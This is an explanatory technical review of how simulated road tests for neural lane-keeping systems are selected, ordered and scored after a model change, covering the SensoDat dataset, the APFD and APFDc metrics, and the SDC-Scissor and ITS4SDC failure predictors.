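# Choosing and ordering simulated road tests for lane-keeping systems after a model change

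## What is tested, and why not run every road after each model change?

A lane-keeping system steers a car so that it stays in its lane. Its driving model is software that takes in camera images, or other information about the road ahead, and outputs steering commands. In much current research, the driving model is a neural network trained on recorded examples of driving rather than programmed with explicit rules. Before trying such a system in traffic, developers run it in a simulator on thousands of roads generated by other programs. A road test is one simulated drive along one generated road, from start to end. A team's full suite is all the road tests available to it.

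Developers often retrain driving models on new data, adjust their settings or replace them. After each change, they need to know whether the car still manages the bends it managed before. Running the full suite again would show this, but it takes several days of computing for every version. Developers can instead run only some of the roads, or start with those most likely to reveal failures. Both options are difficult because developers must choose or order the roads before seeing how the new model drives them.

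### One road test from start to finish

*SBFT/ICST Tool Competition*, by Prakash, Birchler and colleagues, defines the data format for a recurring contest between testing tools. Each road test consists of an identifier and a numbered sequence of (x, y) points that mark the middle of the road on a flat map. The test software draws a smooth centre line through the points with cubic splines, which are short third-degree curves joined end to end without kinks.

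*SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes how an earlier edition of the contest handled the next steps. The first point becomes the starting position and the last one the target. The framework rejects any road that crosses itself, turns too sharply or leaves a fixed square map, 200 metres on a side in that edition. Every test takes place on a sunny day, on flat ground, on a two-lane road with grass on either side, so tests differ only in the shape of the road. *AmbieGen tool at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (Humeniuk, Antoniol and Khomh, 2022) gives a small example of a road with a 15-metre straight, then right turns of 60, 60 and 75 degrees, then a 5-metre straight. The car turns 195 degrees in total and ends up pointing roughly back the way it came.

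The simulator then builds the road, puts a car at the start and hands control to the driving model. Most work on road tests uses BeamNG.tech, a simulator that grew out of a driving game. It models the car as masses joined by springs, so the body can deform as a real one would. The test passes if the car reaches the target without leaving its lane by more than a set limit. Exceeding the limit is an out-of-bounds failure.

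Testers choose that limit, so the same drive could pass under one rule and fail under another. In BeamNG.tech experiments, the limit is usually the share of the car that is outside the lane. With a tolerance of 0.5, as Biagiola and colleagues explain, the test fails once at least half of the car is outside. Their competition used 0.85 for a driver that went at up to 70 km/h, and a much stricter 0.1 for a neural network limited to 25 km/h. In other simulators, the limit is set in metres. In *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Milano-Bicocca, Ali uses the simpler Udacity simulator and counts a failure when the cross-track error, the car's sideways distance from the centre line, exceeds 3 metres.

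A drive produces a log as well as a verdict, so testers can describe each road in two ways. Road features, such as length, turn angles and curvature, can be computed from the road's list of points before any drive. Driving features, such as how much the steering varied or how far the car strayed from the centre line, can be computed only after a drive, and they describe how a particular model drove that road. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, computed 19 road features and 181 driving features for each test they studied. After a model change, the road features are still correct, but the driving features describe the old model.

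### Programs that search for hard roads

Software generates almost all of these roads. Three generators, AmbieGen, Frenetic and FreneticV, produced the test suite used in much of the research, and all three came out of the tool competitions. Each uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate roads, scores each one for difficulty, creates new roads by recombining the better ones and making small random changes, and then repeats the process.

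AmbieGen stores a road as a table with one column per segment. A segment is a straight of 5 to 50 metres or a left or right turn of 5 to 85 degrees. The program makes new roads by crossover, which cuts two roads at the same segment and swaps their tails, and by mutation, which exchanges two segments or changes one value. Humeniuk and colleagues give each road two scores. The first is the largest distance from the lane centre that a simplified car reaches on the road. This car is a set of equations that combines a two-wheeled approximation of a vehicle with a standard path-following rule, so it needs no simulator. The second score measures how much the road differs from a reference road, such as the hardest one found so far. A run evolves 100 roads over 75 generations and returns a set in which no road beats another on both scores.

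Frenetic describes a road by its curvature along its length, using a frame of reference that moves with the curve, and then converts the result to map coordinates. This makes smooth bends easy to generate. Frenetic searches for roads on which the car gets as close as possible to the edge of the road. Only about half of the roads it generates are valid, according to *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (2024). FreneticV, an extension of Frenetic, produces fewer invalid roads.

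Suites made this way grow large because the generators run unattended and can start again from a fresh random population whenever a run ends. In the 2023 competition, the six entrants averaged between 224 and 736 roads each in three hours with the faster of the two drivers.

A less obvious cause of the repetition is the search itself. New roads inherit whole stretches from their parents, so once a bend throws the car off, the algorithm keeps breeding from roads that contain it. Humeniuk and colleagues added their second score because they found that the search otherwise produces many similar tests. Klikovits, Castellano and colleagues (2023), in *Frenetic-lib*, also present variety as one of Frenetic's strengths. But these measures act on the shape of roads, and roads with different shapes can still require the same driving. Ali gives the example of two roads of different lengths but nearly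 identical curvature, which lead to nearly identical steering. Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *Does road diversity really matter in testing automated driving systems?*, question the general assumption that geometrically diverse roads lead to diverse driving. Repetition matters for testing because, according to Biagiola and colleagues, a second failure of the same sort probably exposes the same issue again.

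How hard a road is also depends on the driver. AmbieGen searches for roads on which its simple car fails, while Frenetic searches for roads on which whichever driver it runs with fails. In the 2022 competition, AmbieGen's roads caused an average of 90 failures for BeamNG.tech's built-in driver and 15 for a neural network. Humeniuk and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's lower speed.

### SensoDat and its failing roads

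*SensoDat* (Birchler, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2024) provides the results of running 32,580 generated roads in BeamNG.tech, including the car's path and readings from 81 simulated sensors throughout each drive. Researchers can use these results to test a selection method without running any simulations. One sample record, for a road generated by Frenetic, shows an 11-second drive with no obstacles, an out-of-bounds limit of 0.5 and the result "PASS".

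The dataset paper reports 14 campaigns, but its database holds 36 collections, because most campaigns used two or three generators and each generator's roads went into a separate collection. Ali lists each collection as a separate campaign, which is more convenient because each then has one generator and one set of conditions. All but three collections contain between 866 and 973 roads, and the smallest has 47.

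Published figures disagree on how many of the roads fail, which determines how many failures a reduced suite has to catch. Birchler and colleagues report 19,926 passes and 12,654 failures, a failure share of 38.8%. Ali reports the same result as a 61% pass rate. However, Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues drew a balanced sample of 6,122 roads from SensoDat and write that it includes all the failing ones. That would mean only 3,061 roads fail, or 9.4% of the whole dataset.

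The dataset paper is right. Its counts of passes and failures for each of the 36 collections add up exactly to its totals. The later study describes the 6,122 roads as evenly split between passes and failures, but the same passage first calls them a random selection, which they probably were. An even split within each generator is also impossible, because two of the three subtotals are odd numbers. The totals below add up the counts that Birchler and colleagues give for each collection.

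| Generator | Collections | Roads | Passed | Failed | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbieGen | 13 | 12,496 | 6,752 | 5,744 | 46.0% |
| Frenetic | 13 | 12,135 | 7,813 | 4,322 | 35.6% |
| FreneticV | 10 | 7,949 | 5,361 | 2,588 | 32.6% |
| All | 36 | 32,580 | 19,926 | 12,654 | 38.8% |

The generators were designed to produce roads likely to cause failures, and Birchler and colleagues set the limit at 0.5 because it gave a fairly even mix of passes and failures. A failure share near 40% is therefore not an estimate of how often a lane-keeping system fails on ordinary roads.

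A test's result depends on the driver as much as on the limit. Every result in SensoDat comes from BeamNG.AI, the driver that ships with the simulator. It is not a neural network; Ali classes it as a PID controller, a classical feedback rule that corrects the steering according to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. BeamNG.AI has the geometry of the whole road before the drive starts and plans a path that keeps the car close to the speed limit and, as far as possible, inside the lane. A camera-based network has only the camera's view of the road ahead. A team with a different driving model can therefore reuse SensoDat's roads, but can't assume its model would pass and fail the same ones.

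### What counts as a model change

Developers can change a driving model in several ways, and the old results probably do not survive all of them equally well.

Retraining looks like the mildest change. It keeps the network's structure but changes its weights, the numbers set by training. New training data changes the weights, but even two runs on identical data give different networks, because training starts from random values and proceeds with random steps. Ali notes that retraining the same model may change which inputs fail and why.

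Developers can also change how the car takes a bend by tuning a setting, without touching the driver's code. BeamNG.AI has a "risk factor" that controls its driving style. According to *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2023), a low value such as 0.7 gives smooth driving, while from about 1.2 upwards the car becomes edgy and may cut corners. SensoDat's sample record has it at 1.5.

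The largest model change is a new architecture. Much of this research tests two networks, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur. NVIDIA's DAVE-2 computes a steering angle from one camera image at a time. Chauffeur, from the community around Udacity's self-driving course, adds recurrent layers that carry information from one image to the next, so its steering also depends on recent images. Ali chose the pair partly because he expected them to fail on different roads.

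Going from DAVE-2 to Chauffeur is a much bigger change than a product's weekly update, and few experiments use real weekly updates. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues report that neither BeamNG.AI nor the second driver they tested had any earlier versions, so they studied how to find failures efficiently in a single version of a driver and left successive versions for future work. Much of the evidence on selecting roads "for regression testing" has the same limitation.

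### Selecting, minimising and prioritising

Regression testing means testing again after a change to check whether the change broke something that used to work. The term comes from ordinary software engineering, as do the three standard ways of making such testing more efficient, which Ali defines as follows.

Test minimisation permanently removes redundant tests from the suite. Test selection picks a subset for the current change and keeps the rest for possible use later. Test prioritisation keeps every test but runs those most likely to fail first, so that developers learn of problems early. Minimisation is the riskiest of the three because a deleted test cannot catch a fault that a later change introduces. Ali cites work on conventional programs in which minimised suites missed up to half of the regression faults after significant changes.

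Selection and prioritisation matter most for road tests. According to Prakash and colleagues, entrants in the tool competition had to select roads one year and order them the next, with SensoDat as the benchmark. Other work combines the two tasks. Ali, Stocco and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems*, group similar roads, keep representatives of each group and then rank those. The roads that a team runs first, or the only ones it runs, form the reduced suite. The others are deferred roads, which the team may run later or not at all.

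Regression testing exists to find new failures, which are roads that the old driving model passed and the new one fails. A failing road does not by itself show that a change did harm, because the old model may have failed there too. This definition leaves aside that the same model can pass a road in one simulation and fail it in another. If BeamNG.AI were the old model, every new failure would be among the 19,926 roads it passed. A reduced suite made up entirely of the 12,654 roads it failed would be full of hard roads but could not contain any new failures.

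Most published experiments count the failures of a single model, not the new failures that appear when a changed model replaces it. A method can therefore do very well in these experiments without anyone knowing how well it finds new failures after a model change.

### Why code coverage is little help

Programmers have an established way to choose tests for ordinary software. A tool records which lines of the program each test executes. When a programmer edits some of those lines, the tool picks the tests that execute them. The rest can wait because the edit does not affect them. The share of lines that a set of tests executes is its code coverage, so low coverage means that much of the program is untested.

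Neither use works for a neural network. The network's code is a fixed sequence of arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions, and every camera image goes through all of it. A straight road therefore executes the same lines as the sharpest hairpin in the suite. One road test covers nearly all of the code, so measuring coverage on further tests gives no more useful information.

Knowing what changed does not help to select tests either. Retraining leaves the source code the same but changes the weights, potentially all of them, and every road test uses those weights. A rule that selects every test that uses a changed part would therefore select the full suite each time. Ali adds that a small change in the parameters can shift behaviour in seemingly unrelated places, so an update could affect any road. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as neuron coverage, which counts how many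 of a network's internal units a set of tests activates. Ali concludes that selection for such systems should be based on how similarly the tests behave and how well they cover the range of possible inputs. For lane-keeping, that means using road features and driving features.

### What a full run costs

Choosing and ordering road tests is worthwhile only because simulated tests are slow. A simulated drive has to play out over time while the simulator computes the physics, and Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues write that a single scenario can easily take several minutes. By comparison, 32,580 unit tests of ordinary code, at ten milliseconds each, would finish in under six minutes.

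Ali measured how long it takes to run all of SensoDat. He converted its 32,580 roads to a format that the Udacity simulator accepts and had DAVE-2 drive every one, using two personal computers. He says a full run takes more than 100 hours per model version, but the times he lists for the 36 collections, mostly between five and six hours each, add up to about 195 hours, or 22 seconds per road. Elsewhere in the thesis he gives a figure of more than 1,000 hours. That would require nearly two minutes per road, which doesn't agree with his own measurements, so the lower numbers are the ones to use.

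On one machine, 195 hours is about eight days. Ten machines could finish in less than a day, but they would use the same number of machine hours, and the team would have to repeat the tests for every retrained network and every architecture it compares. Udacity is also a lightweight simulator with simplified physics, which Ali chose partly because it is efficient for large experiments.

Deferring four roads in five would cut the 195 hours to 39. But choosing those roads at random would, on average, also defer four failures in five, or about 10,100 of the 12,654 that BeamNG.AI produced. A selection method is useful only to the extent that it defers fewer failures than random selection does for the same number of roads.

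## How is a shortened or reordered test suite scored?

Researchers usually score a selection method on roads whose test results they already have. They hide the results, let the method choose or order the roads, and then measure how many failing roads it kept or how early it placed them. Several of these scores depend as much on how many roads fail as on how good the method is. In the formulas below, n is the number of roads in the full suite and m is the number that fail.

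### Scores for a reduced suite

Suppose a suite has n roads, m of which fail, and a method selects k roads, f of which fail. Reduction is the share of the suite left out, 1 − k/n, and retention is the share of failing roads kept, f/m. For example, if a suite has 1,000 roads with 100 failures, and the method selects 200 roads that include 60 of those failures, reduction is 80% and retention is 60%. The team misses the other 40 failures unless it runs the deferred roads later.

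Precision is the share of the selected roads that fail, f/k, which is 30% here. Recall is the usual name for retention, f/m, in machine learning, where a program predicts which roads will fail. *Test Case Selection and Prioritization Using Machine Learning* (2021) reviewed 29 studies, found that they define a correct prediction in different ways, and concluded that comparing their precision or recall is meaningless.

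A tool can have high precision and still miss many failures. In *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) scored tools by precision and by simulation time per failure found, but not by recall. On average, one entrant had a precision of 0.74 but selected only 14 roads from suites of about 180. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate of about 10 failures found out of roughly 70, so the tool missed about six in seven.

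Random selection sets the chance level for retention. If a team draws a fraction q of the roads at random, each road has probability q of being drawn, whether it fails or not. The draw therefore contains q × m of the m failing roads on average, which gives an expected retention of q. This holds for any number of failures, even if they all occur on one kind of road. In the example, a random 200 roads would keep 20 of the 100 failures on average, so the method that kept 60 did three times as well as chance. Precision gives the same factor, because 30% is three times the suite's failure share of 10%. In the 2025 competition, the random baseline had a precision of 0.38, close to the share of SensoDat's roads that fail.

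A single random draw can be far from this average when few roads fail. With 10 failures in 1,000 roads, a random fifth of the suite contains two failures on average, but about one draw in eight contains four or more. Researchers therefore need many random draws for a fair comparison.

Retention also has an upper limit, because a reduced suite can't contain more failures than roads. In SensoDat, 12,654 roads fail, so a fifth of the suite (6,516 roads) could retain at most 51% of the failures. Retaining 50% would be nearly perfect there, but mediocre for a fifth of a suite in which 1% of roads fail.

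### Scores for an order

Prioritisation keeps every road, so its scores measure how soon the failures appear. Time to first fault is the total simulation time up to and including the first failing road, and time to last fault is the total up to and including the last failing road.

A short time to first fault is easy to achieve on SensoDat. If m of n roads fail, a random order reaches the first failure after (n + 1)/(m + 1) roads on average, which is fewer than three on that dataset. Time to last fault depends on a single road, so a method that misclassifies one failing road as easy and puts it at the end gets the worst possible score. A team also can't use time to last fault to decide when to stop testing, because it would have to run the rest of the suite to know which failure was the last.

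The average percentage of faults detected, or APFD, takes every failure into account. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) gives the standard formula:

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

TFᵢ is the position of the first test that reveals fault i. In research on road tests, each failing road generally counts as a separate fault, so TFᵢ is the position of the i-th failing road.

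APFD is the mean, over all failing roads, of the share of the suite still to run when the car is halfway through the road's test. For failing road i, that share is 1 − (TFᵢ − ½)/n. The ½ produces the last term of the APFD formula.

Here are two orders of the same ten road tests, three of which fail. Each drive takes 22 seconds, the average that Ali's timings imply for DAVE-2.

| | Good order | Bad order |
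|---|---|---|
| Positions of the failing roads | 1, 2, 4 | 6, 9, 10 |
| Sum of positions | 7 | 25 |
| APFD | 1 − 7/30 + 1/20 = 0.82 | 1 − 25/30 + 1/20 = 0.22 |
| Time to first fault | 22 s | 132 s |
| Time to last fault | 88 s | 220 s |

APFD assumes that the team runs every road, so it can mislead when researchers apply it within a reduced suite. If a method keeps two of these ten roads, and the first one it runs fails while the second passes, APFD for the pair is 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75. This is the highest score possible for two roads, even though the method deferred two of the three failing roads. *Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Test Case Prioritization and Selection in Continuous Integration* (2018) uses a normalised APFD for such cases. This version replaces the 1 at the start of the formula with the share of all failures that the executed tests detect, and multiplies the last term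 by the same share.

### What random and perfect orders score

In a random order, every position from 1 to n is equally likely for a failing road, so its average position is (n + 1)/2. Putting that into the formula gives

1 − (n + 1)/(2n) + 1/(2n) = 0.5

A random order therefore averages exactly 0.5, however many roads fail.

A perfect order puts the m failing roads in positions 1 to m. Those positions add up to m(m + 1)/2, which gives

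1 − (m + 1)/(2n) + 1/(2n) = 1 − m/(2n)

The highest possible score is therefore below 1, and it falls as more roads fail. The worst order, with all the failures at the end, scores m/(2n).

If a method scores 0.80 on a suite of 1,000 roads, the failing roads have an average position of about 200 in its order. If 388 of the roads fail, as in a typical sample of SensoDat, a perfect order would have an average position of 194.5 and a score of 0.81, so the method could barely improve. If only 10 roads fail, a perfect order would have an average position of 5.5 and a score of 0.995. The method is then far from perfect, and a team would run hundreds of passing roads before seeing all ten failures.

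*Revisiting Machine Learning based Test Case Prioritization for Continuous Integration* (2023) corrects for this by subtracting the lowest possible APFD from the measured APFD and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest possible values. The worst order then scores 0, the best scores 1, and a random order still averages 0.5. With the limits derived above, the rescaled score is (APFD − m/(2n)) / (1 − m/n).

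The effect is large enough to matter for published suites. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2021), in *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments*, used three sets of road tests, two with the driver BeamNG.AI at different risk factors and one with Driver.AI. The table applies the formulas to the failure counts of these sets, of SensoDat and of an imaginary suite with few failures.

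| Suite | Share failing | Highest possible APFD | An APFD of 0.75, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI, risk factor 1 | 26% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| BeamNG.AI, risk factor 1.5 | 45% | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Driver.AI | 19% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| SensoDat | 39% | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Imaginary suite | 1% | 0.995 | 0.75 |

The rows for BeamNG.AI at 1.5 and Driver.AI come from almost the same roads. When Birchler and colleagues re-ran the first driver's tests with the second, the failure share fell from 45% to 19%, which raised the APFD ceiling from 0.77 to 0.91. A team that tracks APFD from one model version to the next could therefore see it rise or fall without any change in how well the method orders roads.

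To measure regression testing, researchers can count only new failures in m. A small update may cause very few of them, so the highest possible score is close to 1, but moving one road can change the score a lot. If there are no new failures, APFD is undefined because the formula divides by zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Test Case Prioritization* (2020) criticises earlier studies for entering a perfect 1 in such cases, which inflates the average.

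### Counting simulation time instead of roads

APFD ignores differences in how long roads take to simulate. *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization* (Elbaum and Malishevsky, 2001) introduced a version that accounts for differences in test cost and fault severity. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues apply it to road tests, with simulation time as the cost. They give every failure the same severity because there is no established way to measure severity for self-driving cars. A car that barely exceeds the limit therefore counts as much as one that leaves the road entirely.

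The cost-aware score, APFDc, gives each failing road credit for the simulation time still to come, counted from the middle of its own drive. Let C be the total simulation time, tᵢ the time of the i-th failing road, and CFᵢ the time spent by the end of that road. The time from the start of the failing road to the end of the suite is C − CFᵢ + tᵢ. The original definition subtracts half of the road's own time, which leaves C − CFᵢ + tᵢ/2. Averaging over the m failing roads and dividing by C gives

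APFDc = 1 − (CF₁ + … + CFₘ) / (C × m) + (t₁ + … + tₘ) / (2 × C × m)

If every drive takes the same time, C is n times that time, so the last term becomes 1/(2n) and the formula reduces to ordinary APFD. A random order again averages exactly 0.5, because on average half of the other roads' driving time comes before any given road.

Counting simulation time can change an order's score considerably. For example, a suite might have nine roads that take 20 seconds each and one that takes 120, for a total of 300 seconds. If the only failing road is a short one in second place, APFD is 0.85 whichever road comes first. APFDc is (300 − 20 − 10)/300 = 0.90 if another short road comes first, but (300 − 120 − 10)/300 = 0.57 if the long road does.

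Running times are fairly stable when the same driver repeats a test. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues ran 50 roads ten times each and found that running times varied by about 1%. But they differ between drivers. Driver.AI took 106 hours on the roads that BeamNG.AI finished in 28, so a team can't assume that times from an old driving model will hold for a new one.

### The formula in the 2026 competition reports

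Two reports on the 2026 competitions print a different cost-aware formula. Both Aryan, Starace and colleagues (2026), in *ICST Tool Competition 2026*, and Aryan, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, give

APFDc = 1 − (CF₁ + … + CFₘ) / (C × m) + 1 / (2m)

The last term is wrong. For ten roads of equal cost where only the first fails, the printed formula gives 1 − 1/10 + 1/2 = 1.4, but the score should never exceed 1. The original definition gives 0.95, the same as APFD.

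The published results are strong evidence, but not proof, that the competition's software calculates the cost-aware score (APFDc) with the printed formula, which would mean that the error is not just a misprint. Prakash and colleagues list the score among the software's outputs but do not show how the software calculates it. In both reports, the random baseline averages 0.50 on APFD, as it should, but 0.52 on APFDc, where the original definition would also give 0.50. The organisers averaged over 400 samples of suites, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. The printed formula would give a random order an average of about 0.52 for suites of 10 to 200 roads drawn at random from SensoDat, which is how the organisers built theirs.

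The error inflates scores most when few roads fail. If all drives take equally long, it adds 1/(2m) − 1/(2n) to the score of a suite with n roads and m failures, which is 0.075 for ten roads with four failures but only about 0.004 for 200 roads with 78 failures. The added amount is the same for every order of a suite, so it does not affect which of two tools scores higher on that suite. It can affect comparisons of averages taken over different suites. EagleSemble and ITEP4SDC, two of the tools in the ICST report, returned a valid order for only about one suite in seven, so their averages come from a different mix of suites than the other tools' averages. If those suites were smaller than usual, the error raised these two tools' averages more than the others'.

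### Many failing roads can share one fault

Researchers developed APFD to score the detection of faults, not failing tests. In *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques*, the faults are small errors that researchers deliberately put into a program. They know which tests detect each error, and only the first of those tests to run affects the score. Road-test researchers rarely know which tests reveal the same fault. A neural network's failures can't be traced to a faulty line of code, and 50 failing roads could reflect 50 separate problems or one problem with sharp left turns. *Scalable and Accurate Test Case Prioritization in Continuous Integration Contexts* (2021), which studies ordinary software, also lacks data linking tests to faults, so it assumes that each failing test reveals a distinct fault.

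For generated roads, this assumption probably overstates how many different problems a method finds, because the generators derive new roads from old ones that caused failures. For example, 40 of 100 roads might fail, 38 because the car cuts sharp left turns and two because it reacts too late in S-bends. One method runs the 38 left-turn failures first, then the 60 passing roads, then the two S-bend failures. Another runs one failure of each kind first, then the 60 passing roads, then the remaining 38 failures.

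| | Left-turn failures first | One of each kind first |
|---|---|---|
| APFD, counting 40 failing roads | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| APFD, counting two faults | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Counting roads makes the first order look nearly perfect, although the team would not learn about the S-bends until the 99th road. The second order reveals both problems within two drives but scores far below a random order. Retention has the same weakness, because a reduced suite of the 38 left-turn roads would retain 95% of the failing roads but only half of the faults.

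Some competition organisers have tried to take variety into account. According to *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023), road generators were meant to produce as many diverse failures as possible. The 2025 selection contest included a diversity score, which Birchler and colleagues describe as the mean of the selected roads' curvature profiles. As described, this score measures how sharply the roads bend on average, so forty copies of one road could score the same as forty different roads.

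## Can failing roads be predicted before they are simulated?

A team can save simulation time by predicting each road's result, simulating only the roads likely to fail, and deferring the others. It first simulates some roads and records which ones fail. It then computes road features for each of them and uses these examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts roads into likely passes and likely failures. The classifier can sort a new road in a fraction of a second, using only the road's list of points.

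A single tool's results can vary widely between datasets. ITS4SDC classified 87% of roads correctly on one dataset, but on another it did no better than a program that always predicts "pass".

### SDC-Scissor

Birchler and colleagues introduced the approach for lane-keeping in 2021 with a tool called SDC-Scissor, and later published a revised evaluation. The tool divides a road into straights and turns, then computes 16 features. Six describe the whole road: its length, the direct distance from start to finish, the numbers of left turns, right turns and straights, and the sum of all turn angles. The other ten are the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the turn angles and of the turn radii.

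In the revised version, Birchler and colleagues compared several standard classifiers. Logistic regression gave the most stable results. It multiplies each feature by a weight fitted to the training examples, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(fail) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₆x₁₆))

Here x₁ to x₁₆ are the features and b₀ to b₁₆ are the fitted weights. The alternatives included decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no rules to the features, and random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees by vote.

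The researchers used results from BeamNG.AI at three risk factors and from Driver.AI, which calculates the highest safe speed for each bend from its radius. They trained on 80% of the roads and tested on the rest. In the training data, they duplicated examples of the rarer result until passes and failures were equally common, but they left the test data unchanged. The table gives the results for logistic regression. The last column can be calculated from the others and is also the average retention from randomly selecting the same number of roads.

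| Driver | Share failing | Precision | Retention | Share of roads selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI, risk factor 1 | 26% | 43% | 87% | 54% |
| BeamNG.AI, risk factor 1.5 | 45% | 65% | 78% | 54% |
| BeamNG.AI, risk factor 2 | 96% | 99.6% | 83% | 79% |
| Driver.AI | 19% | 23% | 57% | 46% |

For risk factor 1.5, the published columns for failing and passing roads appear to be swapped. The paper gives a precision of 78% and a recall of 65% for failing roads, but these figures fit the dataset's counts only for passing roads. The table above swaps the columns back.

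Birchler and colleagues conclude that failures are harder to predict for cautious drivers than for reckless ones, but precision rises with the risk factor mainly because more roads fail. At risk factor 2, 96% of the roads fail, so random selection would already reach about 96% precision, compared with the classifier's 99.6%. The classifier improved most on random selection at the most cautious setting of BeamNG.AI, where it retained 87% of failures and random selection retained 54%. For Driver.AI, it was only slightly better than chance.

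The same effect probably explains the accuracy of up to 93.4% reported in the 2021 version. In the revised paper's figures, one classifier has exactly this accuracy on the reckless driver, with 323 of 346 test roads classified correctly. Always answering "fail" would have been correct for 331. The revised abstract reports an accuracy of 70% instead.

### Time saved and failures found

Birchler and colleagues measured savings in simulation time by counting how many roads they had to run before finding ten failures. They repeated this 30 times on sets of roads with different failure rates. Where about 5% of roads failed, random selection needed 171 roads on average and logistic regression needed 98.5, which cut simulation time from 141 minutes to 84. Where about 70% failed, the difference was smaller, at 14 roads versus 11, because even random selection found failures quickly. Across the four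 sets, the time saved ranged from 25% to 48%.

SDC-Scissor was also compared with picking the longest roads, a rule that needs no training. When SDC-Scissor used logistic regression or a random forest, 80% of the roads it selected failed, compared with 60% of the longest roads and 43% of randomly selected roads. All the published percentages for the classifiers and the length rule are multiples of ten, which suggests that each selection contained only ten roads, so the advantage over the length rule may be a difference of only two failing roads.

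A third experiment used the classifier to filter roads as a generator produced them. Each method had six hours. Without a filter, the simulator ran 472 roads and found 195 failures. With a classifier trained on earlier results, it ran 405 roads and found 265 failures. With a second version, which started from only 60 simulated roads and was retrained as new results came in, it ran 378 roads and found 256 failures.

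The published recall implies that the classifier trained in advance rejected about 58 roads that would have caused failures, and the one that started from 60 roads rejected about 176. These losses mattered little here because the generator could always produce more roads. In regression testing, however, the suite is fixed, and a rejected road may be the only one with a particular combination of bends.

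Birchler and colleagues then tried to find the limit of prediction from road features. They added two features based on the area between each stretch of road and a straight line joining its ends, and tried over 700 combinations of classifier settings. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision P and recall R in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best F1 score, averaged over passing and failing roads, was 60%, which they describe as an upper bound. But in their first experiment, logistic regression had already reached about 71% for both kinds of road. The new scores imply a share of failing roads that matches a different dataset, in which 1,334 of 3,559 roads fail. On this data, one classifier scored 77% for passing roads and 0% for failing ones, the same as a program that always answers "pass". The 60% is therefore better treated as a result for one difficult dataset than as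 a general limit.

### ITS4SDC and the order of the bends

SDC-Scissor's features do not record where on the road the bends are. A road with a 100-metre straight followed by a sharp bend has the same length, angles and radii as one with the bend first, but the car reaches the bend at very different speeds on the two roads.

In *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, Güllü, Shah and Pfahl (2025) compared the features of failing and passing roads. Differences they had seen in a small dataset faded as it grew to 10,000 roads. Judging from the drives, this is probably because the danger of a bend depends on how fast the car is going when it gets there. A car can take a sharp bend at the start of a road because it has not yet picked up speed, as *ITS4SDC at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (Güllü, Shah and Pfahl, 2025) also explains. A much gentler bend can cause a failure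 if it comes after a straight. One bend may slow the car enough to make the next one safe, and a bend just before the finish is often harmless because BeamNG.AI is already braking for the end of the road.

Their tool, ITS4SDC, therefore keeps the road's points in order. For each segment between consecutive points, it records the change of direction from the previous segment and the length. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0), (20, 0) and (27, 7) give three segments. The first two are 10 metres long with no change of direction, and the third is 9.9 metres long and turns by 45 degrees. Rotating the whole road on the map doesn't affect these numbers, because the tool records only changes of direction. Each road in their data has 197 points, so it becomes a sequence of 196 pairs of numbers.

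A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes this sequence one pair at a time. It carries memory from step to step, so a long straight can affect how the network evaluates the bend after it. ITS4SDC processes the road in both directions. This suits BeamNG.AI, which adjusts its speed to bends that are still ahead. The tool outputs a number between 0 and 1 and predicts a pass if the number is above 0.5.

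Güllü and colleagues generated their roads with Frenetic and had BeamNG.AI drive them at up to 120 km/h, with a risk factor of 1.5 and an out-of-bounds limit of 0.5. They removed invalid roads, as well as drives in which the car took a shortcut by reversing or swerving towards a nearby finish. Of the 10,000 remaining roads, 3,853 failed. Any out-of-bounds limit from 0.2 to 1 gave the same results in their experiments, which they attribute to the car's tendency to keep sliding once it was well off the road.

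ITS4SDC was tested on each tenth of the 10,000 roads after training on the other nine tenths, and it classified 87% of the roads correctly. Six classifiers based on SDC-Scissor's features classified 57% to 63% of the same roads correctly, and always answering "pass" would have been correct for 61%.

The published precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.90 measure how well ITS4SDC detects passing roads, so they need converting to show how well it detects failures. The tool correctly predicted a pass for 90% of the 6,147 passing roads, or about 5,530. These made up 88% of its pass predictions, and the other 12%, about 750 roads, were failures. It therefore retained about 80% of the failures. It predicted failure for about 3,700 roads, or 37% of the suite, and a random selection of the same size would have retained about 37% of the failures.

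The researchers repeated the test on the 3,559 roads that Birchler and colleagues had used. The last two columns of this table come from the same conversion.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "pass" | Share selected | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 roads | the same set | 0.87 | 0.61 | 37% | 80% |
| 3,559 roads | the same set | 0.63 | 0.63 | 29% | 40% |
| 10,000 roads | 3,559 roads | 0.63 | 0.63 | 41% | 54% |
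| 3,559 roads | 10,000 roads | 0.64 | 0.61 | 21% | 30% |

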